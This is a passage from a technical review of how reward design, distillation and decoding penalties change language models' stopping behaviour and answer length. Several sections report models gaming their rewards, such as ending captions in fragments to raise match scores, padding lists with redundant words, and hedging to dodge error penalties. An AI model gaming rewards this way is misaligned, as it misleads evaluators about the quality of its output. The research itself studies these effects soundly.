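Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva also tried the simpler method of blocking the stop token while the original models wrote captions. The average caption length rose to between 30 and 42 words, but the captions became much less coherent. GPT-4 rated their coherence from 1 to 5. On DOCCI, a set of photographs with long reference captions, the T5 model averaged 2.91 originally, 1.37 with the stop token blocked and 3.45 after training.

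A blocked model usually finished one short caption and began another. In one example, OPT described two children hugging by a Christmas tree, described them again, this time in the middle of a street, and then produced blank lines and fragments of web code. PaliGemma repeated itself in capital letters. OPT's coherence was almost equally poor with two other methods of choosing tokens.

This failure would not have been visible from a content score alone. CAPTURE scores, which measure how well the objects, attributes and relations in a caption match those in the references, improved for every model when the stop token was blocked. For the OPT model on one dataset, blocking gave a slightly higher score than training did.

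The difference arises because training can change the earlier words so that the sentence can continue sensibly. Banning the stop token has no effect until the model would otherwise stop, and by then it has written a complete short caption. The software then shares the stop token's probability among the remaining tokens, but there may be no sensible continuation among them.

### What stop tokens teach a model about length

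Older research suggests another reason why blocked models do badly. In *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) trained pairs of small models on the same examples, but only one model in each pair saw a stop token at the end of each example. They then made both models write sequences longer than any in training. To test only the content, they blocked the stop token in the model trained with stop tokens and cut both outputs at the best length.

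One task was to close nested brackets of two kinds in the right order. With brackets nested up to six deep, both models were trained on sequences of about 200 symbols and tested on sequences of about 2,000. The model without stop tokens scored 98%, compared with 68% for the model with them.

Newman and colleagues then found that the internal states of both models formed a cluster for each arrangement of open brackets. In the model trained with stop tokens, the states also drifted from one side of each cluster to the other as the sequence went on, so they encoded position as well as content. Past the longest training length, the states moved beyond the edges of the clusters and the model's predictions deteriorated. Newman and colleagues suggest that a model has to track length to predict the stop token confidently, and that this tracking fails at lengths not seen in training.

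A second task was to turn instructions such as "walk left twice" into lists of actions. After training on lists of up to 22 actions, the model without stop tokens got 61% of longer lists exactly right, and the model with its stop token blocked got 18%. Once the stop token became the blocked model's most likely choice, its internal state stayed in the region associated with stopping. It then repeated its last action or produced unrelated ones, much as the captioning models did when they kept writing after finishing a caption.

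The effect was weaker in models with the transformer design that current language models use, which scored 58% without stop tokens and 53% with them blocked on the same split of the data. In German-to-English translation, leaving out stop tokens gave no consistent benefit, perhaps because ordinary sentences contain other clues to length. These results from small models show that training on stop tokens can shape how a model represents everything it writes, but they don't establish how much this matters in a modern chatbot.

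### How training changed the captions

In the captioning experiment, Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva tracked the T5 model's stop-token probability on 500 images during training. It fell at first, rose substantially, then fell again. Captions lengthened slowly until about three quarters of the way through the training data, then quickly during the second fall in stop-token probability. The probability of the other tokens stayed mostly stable.

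They offer no firm explanation for the rise. The measured probability may come from the position where each caption ends. If training makes the model skip weak endings and stop only at strong ones, the probability at that position could rise while stopping becomes rarer overall, and a single average can't separate the two changes.

Training changed the structure of the captions as well as their length. PaliGemma originally described "Two young children hugging each other in front of a Christmas tree". After training, it described the children hugging "while standing next to" the tree, in front of a house with lights. Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva argue that the penalty suppresses groups of captions that tend to end early, and that shifts in the model's attention move probability towards captions with a different structure.

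The evidence for this comes from the captions, since successive versions of the same caption gained details in different places and stayed far more coherent than under blocking. Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva did not measure attention or compare the probability of early-ending captions before and after training. The choice of what to train may explain part of the result. The loss depends directly only on the final stop token, but training could change only the bridge, whose output influences every word of the caption, so it could hardly have altered the ending alone.

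### Rewards that leave out the stop token

Removing the stop token from a reward can disturb stopping, even without a penalty. In *A request for clarity over the End of Sequence token*, Hu, Cavicchioli and Capotondi (2023) studied a common method of training captioning models by rewarding short word sequences that match the reference captions. The standard version treats the stop token as part of these sequences, so a caption earns credit for ending where a reference ends, but some programs left the stop token out.

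Hu and colleagues trained the same model with and without the stop token. Without it, captions were only a few words longer, but the model learned to end about half of them in fragments such as "and a" or "in the". These fragments match part of almost any set of references, so the average score rose from 128.9 to 130.9. Removing the fragments lowered it to 127.3. Hu and colleagues also inspected the code of recent captioning projects and found that 8 of 25 omitted the stop token. They could not check the code of 5 more.

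In another experiment, the missing signal made length run away. Zhang and colleagues, in an appendix to their paper on Self-Rewarding PPO, describe a failed version of their method. They began with a language model that had learned from example answers, and compared it with the same model before that training. Each token earned this reward:

reward = log(probability after training on examples) − log(probability before)

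The model's answers kept getting longer and their quality declined. Zhang and colleagues say this happened because almost every token earned a reward of zero or more, whatever it contributed, and the stop token had no distinctive reward. An extra sentence therefore nearly always increased the total reward.

The first cause follows from the definition of the reward. When a model samples text from its own probabilities, the average reward at any position is the KL divergence between the two versions of the model. This is the KL penalty described earlier with its sign reversed. Because the average is never negative, longer answers tend to receive more total reward.

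Zhang and colleagues stopped the growth in length by summing the same rewards over the whole answer and giving the total at the stop token. They conclude that the model no longer had an incentive to write at length. But the total is the same in both versions, so a long answer that received more reward before still does. The change delays the reward until the end of the answer, which matters because their PPO program multiplies later prediction errors by 0.95 for each token between them and the token being updated.

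Suppose each token gets a reward of 0.02, the stop token gets nothing, and the prediction network still predicts zero everywhere. A model that has written 100 tokens can stop or write 100 more. With a reward at every token, stopping gets no credit and continuing gets about 0.4. With the sum given at the end, stopping gets a credit of 2, while continuing leads to a reward of 4, of which only about 0.02 is credited to the decision to continue. The repair reverses the immediate incentive without changing the total reward. A better prediction network would weaken this effect, so the repair may not work in every program.

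Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) used a similar reward at every token in *Beyond Imitation* and report good results. Their comparison model was a copy saved halfway through training on the examples. This copy is much closer to the final model than an untrained one, so the average reward per token should be smaller. They write that this comparison "cancels length bias". By the argument above, the average reward is still zero or more at the start, so the comparison reduces the incentive to continue but may not remove it.

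They also tested the reward without any comparison model. The reward is then the logarithm of a probability, which is never positive, so each further token can only lower the total and the best policy is to stop early. With Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to those of the starting model in 49.8% of cases on one benchmark, compared with 60.6% for the full method. Giving the reward only at the stop token, as Zhang and colleagues did, resulted in 57.9%. These percentages measure quality, and the comparison doesn't include answer lengths, so it supports the length explanation only indirectly.

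### Distillation that suppresses the stop token

The clearest evidence that a falling stopping probability lengthens answers comes from an accident during distillation, a method of training a small "student" model to learn from a larger "teacher". In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer, and its reward for each token is the logarithm of the probability the teacher gave that token minus the logarithm of the probability the student gave it.

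Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *When EOS Tokens Disagree* that this reward can penalize a student for stopping at the right place. A base model, which has not yet learned to chat, tends to end with an end-of-document token instead of the end-of-turn token that chat models use. If the student gives its own stop token a probability of 0.8 and the teacher gives that token 0.001, the reward is about −6.7, even if the teacher would also end the answer there.

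When the student was a small Qwen3 base model, the probability it gave its usual stop token fell from roughly 0.8 to near zero, and many of its answers to mathematics problems ran to the length limit. The student could not switch to the teacher's stop token because it gave that token a probability of about one in a hundred billion and so almost never sampled it. Llama and Gemma models failed in the same way.

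The fall in probability partly reflects how Yang and colleagues measured it. They recorded it at the last position of each answer, including answers cut off by the length limit, where the stopping probability would be low anyway. Their comparison of remedies is better evidence. Answers grew just as before when the software merely accepted either token as an ending, but stayed much closer to the teacher's length when training treated the two tokens as a single act of stopping. Two other changes to how training handled the stop tokens also kept answers much closer to that length. Training treated the words in the answer the same way throughout, so suppressing the stop token must have caused much of the growth.

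Unfamiliar subject matter explained little of the extra text. The student models often reached the correct answer early and then repeated themselves, and accuracy gains sometimes persisted even when outputs became much longer. On mathematics problems, a model that can't stop may therefore write a lot of unnecessary text without making new factual claims. The captioning models still had more of the image to describe, and they added both correct and false details.

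Mismatched stop tokens don't explain every case. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, on the model K2-Horizon, length levelled off for a while and then rose until almost every answer hit the limit, even with the correction in place. They did not determine the cause. *SimpleOPD* (2026) also reports rising length, repetition and truncation during distillation. As remedies, it proposes leaving special tokens out of the training signal and penalising the student for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

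In *How Much Do Teacher Bridges Matter in Interleaved On-Policy Distillation?*, Chen, Yao and Kong (2026) observed a similar collapse when both student and teacher were chat models from the Qwen3 family, which makes a mismatch between the two a less likely cause. They tested the student on 512 mathematics questions after different amounts of training on its own answers.

| Training updates | Answers that hit the length limit | Accuracy |
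|---|---|---|
| 0 | not reported | 45.1% |
| 2 | 23 | 45.5% |
| 4 | 42 | 48.7% |
| 8 | 189 | 45.6% |

In an earlier run that also collapsed, the student kept correcting itself in most of the cut-off answers, writing "Wait" again and again. Chen and colleagues count an answer as correct only if it ends with a stop token, so the drop in accuracy at eight updates may be due more to unfinished answers than to worse mathematics.

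They also found that low numerical precision can hide the problem. In their main tests, they ran the models with 16-bit numbers, which round away most of a small change in the weights. When they tested models from a related experiment at full 32-bit precision, the models often kept writing until the length limit after only four updates.

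## Training experiments that penalise errors and unwanted phrases

Training a language model against false claims has mostly made its answers shorter. Where answers grew longer, the training also rewarded extra content or did not penalise it. Much of this evidence comes from systems that check each claim but give the whole answer one score, so a false claim lowers the reward for every token. The experiments that target particular tokens mostly concern mathematical reasoning and tool use. All of them report claims, coverage, errors or loops rather than the stopping probability, so they show whether answers changed but not whether the stop token became less likely.

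### Failing an answer for one unsupported sentence

In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train two small models, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on 4,000 prompts, half of which came with a source document. Another language model labelled each sentence of an answer as supported, unsupported, contradicted or not factual. The grounding-only reward was 1 if the answer had no unsupported or contradicted sentences and 0 otherwise, regardless of how much useful content it contained.

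Four other rewards gave credit for content. The proxy reward added a small bonus that grew with the number of supported sentences, and another if the judge preferred the answer to the original model's. The three checklist rewards used a list of points that a good answer to each question should cover. An answer could score up to 0.8 for required points and, once it had covered all of them, up to 0.2 more for optional points. Two of these rewards combined the checklist with grounding, and the third used the checklist alone and did not penalise errors.

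The table gives averages over four benchmarks. The first figure in each cell is for the Qwen model and the second for the DeepSeek model.

| Reward | Fully supported answers | Coverage score | Factual sentences per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21%, 21% | 0.46, 0.36 | 16.0, 19.4 |
| Grounding only | 41%, 51% | 0.33, 0.16 | 11.7, 8.6 |
| Grounding and proxies | 31%, 50% | 0.42, 0.22 | 19.9, 8.9 |
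| Grounding and checklist | 26%, 50% | 0.48, 0.46 | 23.0, 17.3 |
| Grounding, checklist and preference | 27%, 38% | 0.50, 0.46 | 24.9, 17.8 |
| Checklist only | 10%, 15% | 0.55, 0.53 | 36.0, 34.5 |

The grounding-only reward cut the number of factual sentences by 27% in the Qwen model and by more than half in the DeepSeek model. (In Wang and colleagues' results for each benchmark, the DeepSeek figures for the grounding-only and proxy rewards are swapped, but the two sets are close enough that this matters little.) The fall might have been larger if Wang and colleagues had not given a fixed negative reward to answers too short to judge. They added this penalty because answers shrank sharply within a few training steps in early runs with the DeepSeek model.

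Shorter answers also account for much of the apparent gain in accuracy, because a shorter answer has fewer sentences that could be wrong. On one benchmark, where models answer from a supplied document, the grounding-only reward cut the DeepSeek model's answers from about 18 factual sentences to 7, and the share of fully supported answers rose from 37% to 76%. If errors were independent and each sentence were as reliable as before, the shortening alone would have raised that share to about 67%.

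The Qwen model's loss of coverage is uncertain because about 70% of it comes from a single benchmark, in which models write biographies from memory. The original model scored 0.39 on it, while every trained version scored below 0.05, even the one trained only to cover the checklist. An inconsistency in measurement therefore seems a more likely cause than the penalty. On the other three benchmarks together, coverage fell only from 0.48 to 0.43. The DeepSeek model's coverage fell on all four benchmarks.

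The results fit the earlier arithmetic, which showed that when a rule penalises false claims and doesn't reward true ones, the best policy is to say as little as possible. An all-or-nothing score also caps the penalty, because once one false sentence has failed the answer, a second doesn't lower the score. If the reward increases with content as well, a model that has probably already made an error gains by continuing. This may be why the Qwen model wrote more under all three mixed rewards than before training.

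By contrast, when the reward gave equal weight to grounding and the checklist, the DeepSeek model wrote slightly fewer factual sentences than before, but it covered more of the required points and more than doubled its share of fully supported answers. A penalty for errors therefore need not make answers less complete if the reward also specifies what they should contain.

When the DeepSeek model was trained on the checklist alone, which rewards coverage and ignores errors, its biographies grew from about 13 factual sentences to about 31. Its coverage stayed at about 0.05, and almost none of its answers were fully supported. The added text was on subjects the model knew little about, as the third link of the claim predicts, but it came from a reward for content rather than a penalty.

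### Which claims disappear

An earlier experiment by the same group helps show whether penalties remove true or false claims. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and MiMo-7B. An answer earned 1 point only if every claim in it was supported. It lost up to 0.2 for being uninformative and 0.2 for faults such as meaningless repetition. Including true content therefore affected the score much less than avoiding a single error.

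Both models made fewer claims on all three long-answer benchmarks, with falls of 32% to 62% in the version of the training that Wang and colleagues adopted. The researchers also report the share of claims that were correct. We can use this share and the total number of claims to calculate how many true and false claims an average answer contained, shown here for Qwen3-4B.

| Task | All claims | True claims | False claims |
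|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies from memory (FActScore) | 16.6 → 8.0 | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |
| Factual questions from memory (LongFact) | 22.6 → 14.7 | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |
| Questions about a supplied document (FACTS Grounding) | 8.5 → 4.2 | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 |

On the biographies, where most of the original claims were false, training removed about ten false claims per answer, with no net loss of true ones. On the other two tasks, where the model was already mostly right, it removed about three true claims for every false one. Similarly, MiMo-7B's biographies lost about 8 false claims and fewer than 1 true claim, while its LongFact answers lost about 5 true claims and 2 false ones.

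The penalty removed the most errors on subjects the model knew least about, and its main drawback was lost information on subjects the model knew well. This is nearly the opposite of the suspicion that penalties push a model into subjects it knows little about. Because the experiment didn't measure coverage against a checklist, it can't show whether the missing true claims were important.

Some of the reduction came from the models refusing more often. Human evaluators found that the trained Qwen models declined to answer about 30% of the biography questions, and the scoring counted an answer with no claims as correct. If refusals contained no claims, the biographies the models did write averaged about 11 claims, still well below the original 16.6.

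Refusing may also depend on the prompt. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues told the model in half of its training prompts to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When they left that instruction out of the test prompts, the model did not recognise any of the unanswerable questions.

The researchers tried two ways of restoring detail. One gave a bonus when a judge found the answer more informative than the original model's. This barely raised the number of claims, perhaps because the judge preferred the shorter and more accurate answers to the original ones, which contained many errors. The other rewarded the model for making as many claims as the original model. The number of claims recovered late in training, but this method was the least accurate on every benchmark. Rewarding claims without checking whether they were true or relevant brought back the errors that the penalty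 had removed.

### Rewarding repairs instead of penalising errors

Training can also reduce errors while leaving the number of claims unchanged. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B to repair its own false claims. They used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. One probe marks each checkable claim, and another estimates the probability that the claim is false. When that probability is high, the software shows the model its claim again in a separate prompt, and the model can keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections.

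The reward multiplies this score by ratings for clarity and relevance. The reward therefore applies to the tokens of the repair, not to the false span. The training never directly penalised a false claim in the original answer, and it did not reward the model for leaving one out.

The trained model nonetheless produced 10% fewer hallucinations than the original when no repairs were inserted. It made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. When another language model compared 1,000 pairs of answers for completeness, clarity, specificity and accuracy, it chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time. The improvement is therefore unlikely to be due to briefer or vaguer answers.

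The result is consistent with the reward arithmetic, since making fewer claims doesn't improve any part of this reward. But it doesn't test the first link, because a penalty on the false spans might have affected stopping differently.

Prasad and colleagues also ran the complete system, which inserts each repair into the answer before the model continues. Hallucinations fell by 58% in total, and the number of claims fell to 59.1. The larger fall in claims came from changing the text while the model was writing, not from training alone. The researchers suggest that the model becomes more cautious after its own corrections appear in the text. In rare cases, repeated or severe repairs caused the rest of the answer to break down.

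### When extra words cost nothing

A scoring rule can make answers longer if it rewards correct words but doesn't penalise redundant ones. In *AffectGPT-R1*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to watch a video and list the emotions a person in it shows, with no fixed vocabulary. The reward compares the list with human labels after grouping words of similar meaning. Adding "glad" to a list that already contains "happy" therefore doesn't lower the reward, and each further word might match a label. During training, the model began to produce long lists full of redundant emotion words.

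Lian and colleagues then multiplied the reward by a factor that shrinks when the list is too long. If the human labels contain k words and the model's list contains a larger number n, the three versions they tried are

strict: 1 / (n − k + 1)

medium: k / n

mild: log k / log n

For three labels and a list of six words, the factors are 0.25, 0.5 and about 0.61. All three versions prevented overlong lists and lowered the accuracy score only slightly, from 68.39 without a penalty to 68.05 with the mild version and 67.44 with the strict one. The strict version also made the reward deteriorate. A follow-up by Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *AffectGPT-RL*, found the same pattern. Both comparisons record whether the lists were overlong but not by how much.

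The growth occurred when extra words carried no penalty, so it doesn't support the claim that penalising words delays stopping. It does show how strongly a model can respond when extra attempts aren't penalised. A fact-checking system that rewards each true claim and misses some false ones would create a similar incentive.

### Hedging as a way around the penalty

A model can also avoid a penalty on false claims by making its claims less definite. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes this problem in training models to write detailed image captions. A caption might say that an awning is "red or orange", or that a sign "might be" a menu. Such phrases lower the risk of a definite error but add words and tell the reader less. Counting the claims or measuring the caption's length would not reveal this loss of information.

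The method compares the model's caption with a reference caption, lists the differences and checks each one against the image. The judge can mark invented details and omissions as errors. It also treats hedging as an error when the image is clear, and repetition as an error when it adds no information. The training program then combines the errors into one score for the whole caption, so the method doesn't penalise individual tokens even though it checks individual claims.

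A further factor discourages habitual hedging:

reward × exp(−c × number of hedging phrases above the allowance)

The constant c sets the strength of the penalty. The allowance depends on the caption's length and leaves room for some genuine uncertainty, such as when a word on a sign is too blurred to read.

One version of the reward divides the severity of the model's errors by the number of differences that the judge finds, much like the averaged penalty discussed earlier. A caption with one severe error among four differences scores 0.75, and adding four correct details that the reference lacks would raise the score to 0.875. Because the judge counts hedges and repetition as errors, this rule can encourage useful detail rather than the filler that a simple average over sentences would encourage.

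For comparison, the experiment used rewards in which the judge gave each caption an overall score from 0 to 10. Captions soon became much shorter under these rewards. They contained fewer invented details but left out more of the important ones, especially when the judge had no reference caption. Captions stayed longer under the claim-based rewards.

The weight that the claim-based reward gave to severe errors affected how many details the model invented relative to how many it omitted. The table gives the average number of invented and omitted details per image, on 160 images with captions written by people.

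| Weights for minor, moderate and severe errors | Invented details | Missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

A heavier penalty for serious errors produced more cautious captions, as expected from the claim-by-claim arithmetic. These three runs left out the extra factor for hedging, so some of the drop in invented details could reflect vaguer wording. The judge's labels also contain errors. Human experts checked about 300 labels and agreed with 87% of them.

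### Retraining the token that starts a loop

Some training methods do act on a single token, and one of them, Antidoom, offers the clearest evidence of side effects. The AI developer Liquid AI published it in July 2026 for models that repeat the same passage until they reach their length limit. In Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, the model answers difficult mathematics and coding prompts, and the developers search its outputs for a passage of at least 60 characters that occurs at least four times in a row. The method then discourages the first token of the first repeat.

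At that position, the program collects up to 20 other tokens to which the model gave a high probability. Training raises their scores relative to the rejected token. It also keeps the scores of all remaining tokens, which would normally include the stop token, close to their original values. This should largely prevent the squeezing effect described earlier.

Antidoom reduced the share of looping outputs from 10.2% to 1.4% in an early version of Liquid AI's LFM2.5-2.6B. In Qwen3.5-4B, it reduced the share from 22.9% to 1% when the software always chose the most likely token. Test scores rose in both models. Liquid AI attributes its own model's higher scores entirely to removing loops that had kept the model from reaching answers it could already produce.

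The method probably shortens outputs on average, although Liquid AI reports looping rates and test scores, not output lengths. Suppose a normal output takes 8,000 tokens and a loop runs to a 32,000-token limit. Reducing the share of outputs that loop from 10.2% to 1.4% would then shorten the average output by about 20%, even if the stopping probability in normal outputs didn't change. Discouraging a word can therefore help a model stop by returning it to text with a natural ending.

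The main risk of penalising the tokens that start loops is that they are also useful elsewhere. In the LFM model, "the" started 11.4% of loops, "So" 4.5%, "Alternatively" 3.2% and "Wait" 2.6%, but "Wait" can also introduce a helpful check. Suppressing common tokens too strongly damages reasoning, so Liquid AI limits how often any one token appears in the training examples.

Liquid AI typically stops training once the alternatives beat the rejected token in 35% of examples, because longer training tended to degrade the model and often created new loops. Even a successful round can expose other tokens that start loops elsewhere, so the company sometimes repeats the procedure. A model that passes a test for its old loops may still need testing for new ones.

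### Penalties on punctuation, reasoning words and tool calls

Punctuation presents a similar difficulty. Pei and colleagues tested how well their filter, described earlier, confines the penalty to careless reasoning. The filter reduces the weight on style tokens, but the average style token still received between 2.6 and 3.5 times as much weight as the average mathematical one. The ratio was 5.4 for an older method, which trains a model to imitate the answers it gives after seeing the solution.

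Pei and colleagues' training also needs a term that keeps the model close to its original behaviour. When they removed it, the model drifted back and forth and training collapsed at around step 120. By then, the filter no longer picked out careless reasoning reliably. A penalty that targets the right tokens at first can therefore become less accurate as the model changes.

With the full method, average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose by 2.3, 7.5 and 6.0 percentage points for three Qwen3 models, from smallest to largest. The training used no correct answers and gave no separate reward for useful content. In the middle-sized model, words that signal rechecking, such as "Wait", rose from 3.6 to 7.5 per answer on three sets of competition problems. Almost all of the increase came from two sets, while the third stayed at about 7.

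This experiment is perhaps the closest of those described here to a penalty that delays stopping. It discourages premature conclusions, among other faults, and the model then rechecks its work more often. Merzouk and colleagues estimate that a retraction increases the amount of text still to come, which suggests that the answers grew longer. However, the published comparison counts words that signal rechecking, not the length of the answers. Any extra reasoning also came with higher accuracy, unlike adding doubtful facts to a biography.

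A model can make a mistake when using a tool and still complete its task. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes training large models to carry out long tasks with software tools. Automatic rules flag the tokens in format errors and faulty tool calls, such as a call with an invalid tool name. The flagged tokens earn no credit if the attempt succeeds, and receive a larger penalty than the other tokens if it fails.

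Larger penalties increase the total negative pressure on the model, which Xiaomi warns can cause uncontrolled growth in entropy, meaning that the model spreads its probability over more and more tokens. To compensate, the program reduces the penalty on the remaining tokens in failed attempts. Suppose a failed attempt has 100 tokens, each with a penalty of 1, and the program triples the penalty on 10 flagged tokens. It then lowers the penalty on the other 90 to about 0.78, which keeps the total at 100. In successful attempts, it moves the credit taken from flagged tokens to the others. The actual calculation covers a whole training batch and limits the adjustment to either group.

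The rules usually won't flag the stop token. In failed attempts, the adjustment weakens the push against stopping by the same factor as the push against unflagged words that continue the text. It should therefore limit broad damage without favouring longer or shorter answers. Xiaomi also penalised successful attempts that were much longer than others at the same task, so the overall trend in length doesn't reflect the segment penalties alone. Despite that length penalty, token use generally rose with test scores during training.

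### How the results compare with the theory

The way rewards are calculated predicts these results better than the idea that penalising content generally makes stopping less likely. Models wrote less when one error could remove the whole reward, and more when the reward increased with content or redundant words carried no penalty. The strictest rules removed reliable information along with errors, which is also broadly as expected.

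The predictions about individual logits remain largely untested. Whole-answer scores don't show how penalising a single word affects the stop token, and Antidoom is designed to limit changes to the rest of the vocabulary. Experiments with Pei and colleagues' penalty come closer to testing the predictions, but they would also need to measure length and the probability of stopping at the ends of sentences.

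| Training design | Observed effect | Match with the theory |
|---|---|---|
| One unsupported sentence fails the answer, with no reward for content | 27% fewer factual sentences in one model and over half fewer in another | Yes, much shorter answers |
| One false claim fails the answer, with a small charge for uninformative answers | 32% to 62% fewer claims | Yes, shorter answers |
| Error penalty combined with a reward for content | More factual sentences in the Qwen model, fewer in the DeepSeek model | Partly, as the two incentives compete |
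| Reward for covering a checklist, with no charge for errors | About twice as many factual sentences | Yes, longer answers |
| Reward for repairing flagged claims | Almost no change in the number of claims | Yes, as the reward favours neither direction |
| Reward for matching emotion words, with redundant words free | Longer lists | Yes, longer answers |
| Heavier charge for severe caption errors | Fewer invented details, more missing facts | Yes, more cautious content |
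| Preference against a token that starts a loop | Far fewer endless outputs | No clear prediction for length |
| Filtered penalty on careless reasoning | More words that signal rechecking, length unknown | Untested |
| Extra penalty on faulty tool calls | No separate measurement of length | Untested |

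## Experiments with penalties applied while the model is writing

Researchers can compare text generated with and without a penalty. In most experiments the penalty shortened the text, as expected from the softmax arithmetic. The exceptions were penalties applied to the stop token itself and penalties strong enough to make the text incoherent.

### Repetition, presence and frequency penalties

Many programs that run language models offer three penalties against repetition. Each lowers the logit z of a token that already appears in the text:

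repetition penalty: z becomes z / r if z is positive, and z × r if z is negative

presence penalty: z becomes z − a

frequency penalty: z becomes z − b × n

Here n is the number of times the token has appeared, and r, a and b set the strength of the penalties. The repetition and presence penalties apply once, however often the token has appeared, while the frequency penalty grows each time it appears.

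Suppose a model has just finished a sentence in a short biography. The table shows its next-token probabilities with r = 1.2, a = 0.5 and b = 0.5.

| Token | Logit | Times used | No penalty | Repetition | Presence | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "She" | 3 | 4 | 64% | 53% | 55% | 21% |
| Stop token | 2 | 0 | 24% | 32% | 33% | 58% |
| "The" | 1 | 1 | 9% | 10% | 7% | 13% |
| "However" | 0 | 0 | 3% | 4% | 5% | 8% |

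The stop token becomes more likely under all three penalties because the text doesn't yet contain it. Under the frequency penalty it becomes the most likely token, so greedy search would end the biography here.

The repetition penalty's effect also depends on the absolute size of the logits, so the same setting can have very different effects in two models. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the original probabilities unchanged, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. But dividing by a penalty of 1.2 removes about 2.2 from a logit of 13 and only 0.5 from a logit of 3. With the larger logits, the same penalty raises the stopping probability to 66% instead of 32%.

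All three penalties also lower the logit of the full stop, one of the most common tokens. A model may then join clauses with "and" instead of ending the sentence, and so reach fewer points where it could end the answer. Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025) warn in *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* that a strong repetition penalty can stop a model from using basic tokens such as spaces and full stops.

### End-of-turn markers from earlier in a chat

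In a chat, the stop token may already count as used, because the prompt contains the earlier turns and some chat formats end every turn with the same token that the model must produce to finish its reply.

In *hf transformers repetition penalty*, wassname (2026) reproduces the source code for the penalty from Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library. According to the code comments, the penalty counts tokens in the prompt by default for most language models. The code makes no exception for stop tokens, so an end-of-turn marker from an earlier message lowers the logit of the marker that would end the new reply. Because the penalty applies only once per distinct token, one earlier marker has the same effect as twenty.

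Counting an earlier marker as a use of the stop token can reverse the penalty's effect. In the version of the example with larger logits, the stopping probability is 24% without a penalty. A repetition penalty of 1.2 raises it to 66% if the stop token counts as unused, but lowers it to 21% if an earlier marker counts as a use. With the smaller logits, the same penalty gives 32% if the stop token counts as unused and 25% if the marker counts, so counting the marker cancels most of the rise.

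Programmers can avoid the problem with a setting called prompt_ignore_length, which excludes the prompt from the count. An example in the code comments shows that this also changes the wording. A small model continues the prompt "I'm not going to", and its second sentence begins "I'll just have to" when the prompt is counted. Excluding the prompt changes that opening to "I'm going to have to", which reuses words from the prompt.

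The code shows that a repetition penalty can discourage a model from stopping in a chat, but it doesn't show how much longer real answers become. The increase depends on the chat format and the size of the model's logits, and it occurs only if an operator sets r above 1. According to the code comments, the paper that introduced the penalty suggested a value of about 1.2.

### Why Penalty Decoding needed a target length

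In *Penalty Decoding*, Zhu, Hao and Wang (2023) tried to stop GPT2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, from repeating itself. They gave the model the opening of a web document and let it write up to 128 tokens with greedy search and a repetition penalty. They report that a large penalty can make texts short because the software picks the stop token too early.

With a repetition penalty alone, texts were 9% shorter on average than with plain greedy search. Some of this difference may come from the penalty breaking loops, since plain greedy search often repeated itself and kept going.

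To counter early stopping, Zhu and colleagues changed the stop token's logit according to the distance from a target length:

new stop logit = r × old stop logit × (target length − current length)

Suppose the old logit is −2, r is 1.5 and the target is 128 tokens. With 100 tokens to go, the new logit is −300, which makes stopping practically impossible. One token before the target it is −3, and at the target it is 0. However, the published formula delays stopping only when the old logit is negative. An old logit of 2 would become 300 with 100 tokens to go, and the text would end at once.

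In tests by Zhu and colleagues, the length term made texts 15% longer. The 128-token limit probably hid part of the increase. A score for similarity to human writing rose from 92.8 to 96.1, though they caution that this score is sensitive to length. They did not test whether the added text was factually accurate.

The method also counts repetitions only within the last 100 tokens, because penalties that build up over a whole text can make it drift off topic. Even with this limit, the software skipped the model's most likely token at 44% of positions. A repetition penalty this strong changes much of the text, so its effect on length can't be due to the stop token's logit alone.

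### Frequency penalties in long reasoning

The frequency penalty causes a different kind of failure in reasoning models, whose outputs can be thousands of tokens long. Ginart and colleagues tested QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-14B on science and mathematics questions with a limit of 24,000 tokens.

The penalty grows with each use of a token and is not adjusted for the length of the text. If commas make up 2% of the tokens, the model has written 100 of them after 5,000 tokens. With a penalty of b = 0.3 per use, the comma's logit has then fallen by 30, which effectively bans commas. According to Ginart and colleagues, the model then repeats one token until the penalty on it becomes too large, picks another, and repeats that.

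The frequency penalty failed in this way even at low strengths. The repetition penalty did better because it doesn't accumulate, but up to about 4% of outputs fell into loops when sampling strongly favoured the most likely tokens.

As the frequency penalty suppresses repeated words, an unused stop token gains a growing advantage over them, but so do thousands of other unused tokens. Once the text has turned into nonsense, an ending may be no more plausible than any of those other tokens, so the penalty may not make the model stop early. Ginart and colleagues report loops and test scores but not output lengths, so this explanation remains untested.

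An alternative, the LZ penalty, is based on file compression, which saves space by replacing a repeated phrase with a reference to an earlier copy. The penalty adjusts each token's logit according to how many bits the token would add to a compressed version of the recent text. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the adjustment is about +17 for a token absent from the last few hundred tokens and about +6 for one that last appeared 64 tokens back. It can fall to about −1 for a token that extends a repeated phrase. The software multiplies these values by 0.15 before adding them to the logits.

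This almost eliminated loops without lowering test scores. By the same formula, the stop token and every other unused token gain 1.65 over a word that last appeared 64 tokens back. The window also limits the problem with chat prompts, because an end-of-turn marker from an earlier message falls outside it once the reply is about 550 tokens long.

### Penalties on changes of approach

Other experiments penalise a fixed list of words that signal hesitation or a change of approach, whether or not the model has already used them. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* that reasoning models often drop a promising approach too early. Wrong answers averaged 225% more tokens than correct ones, and changes of approach were 418% more frequent in them.

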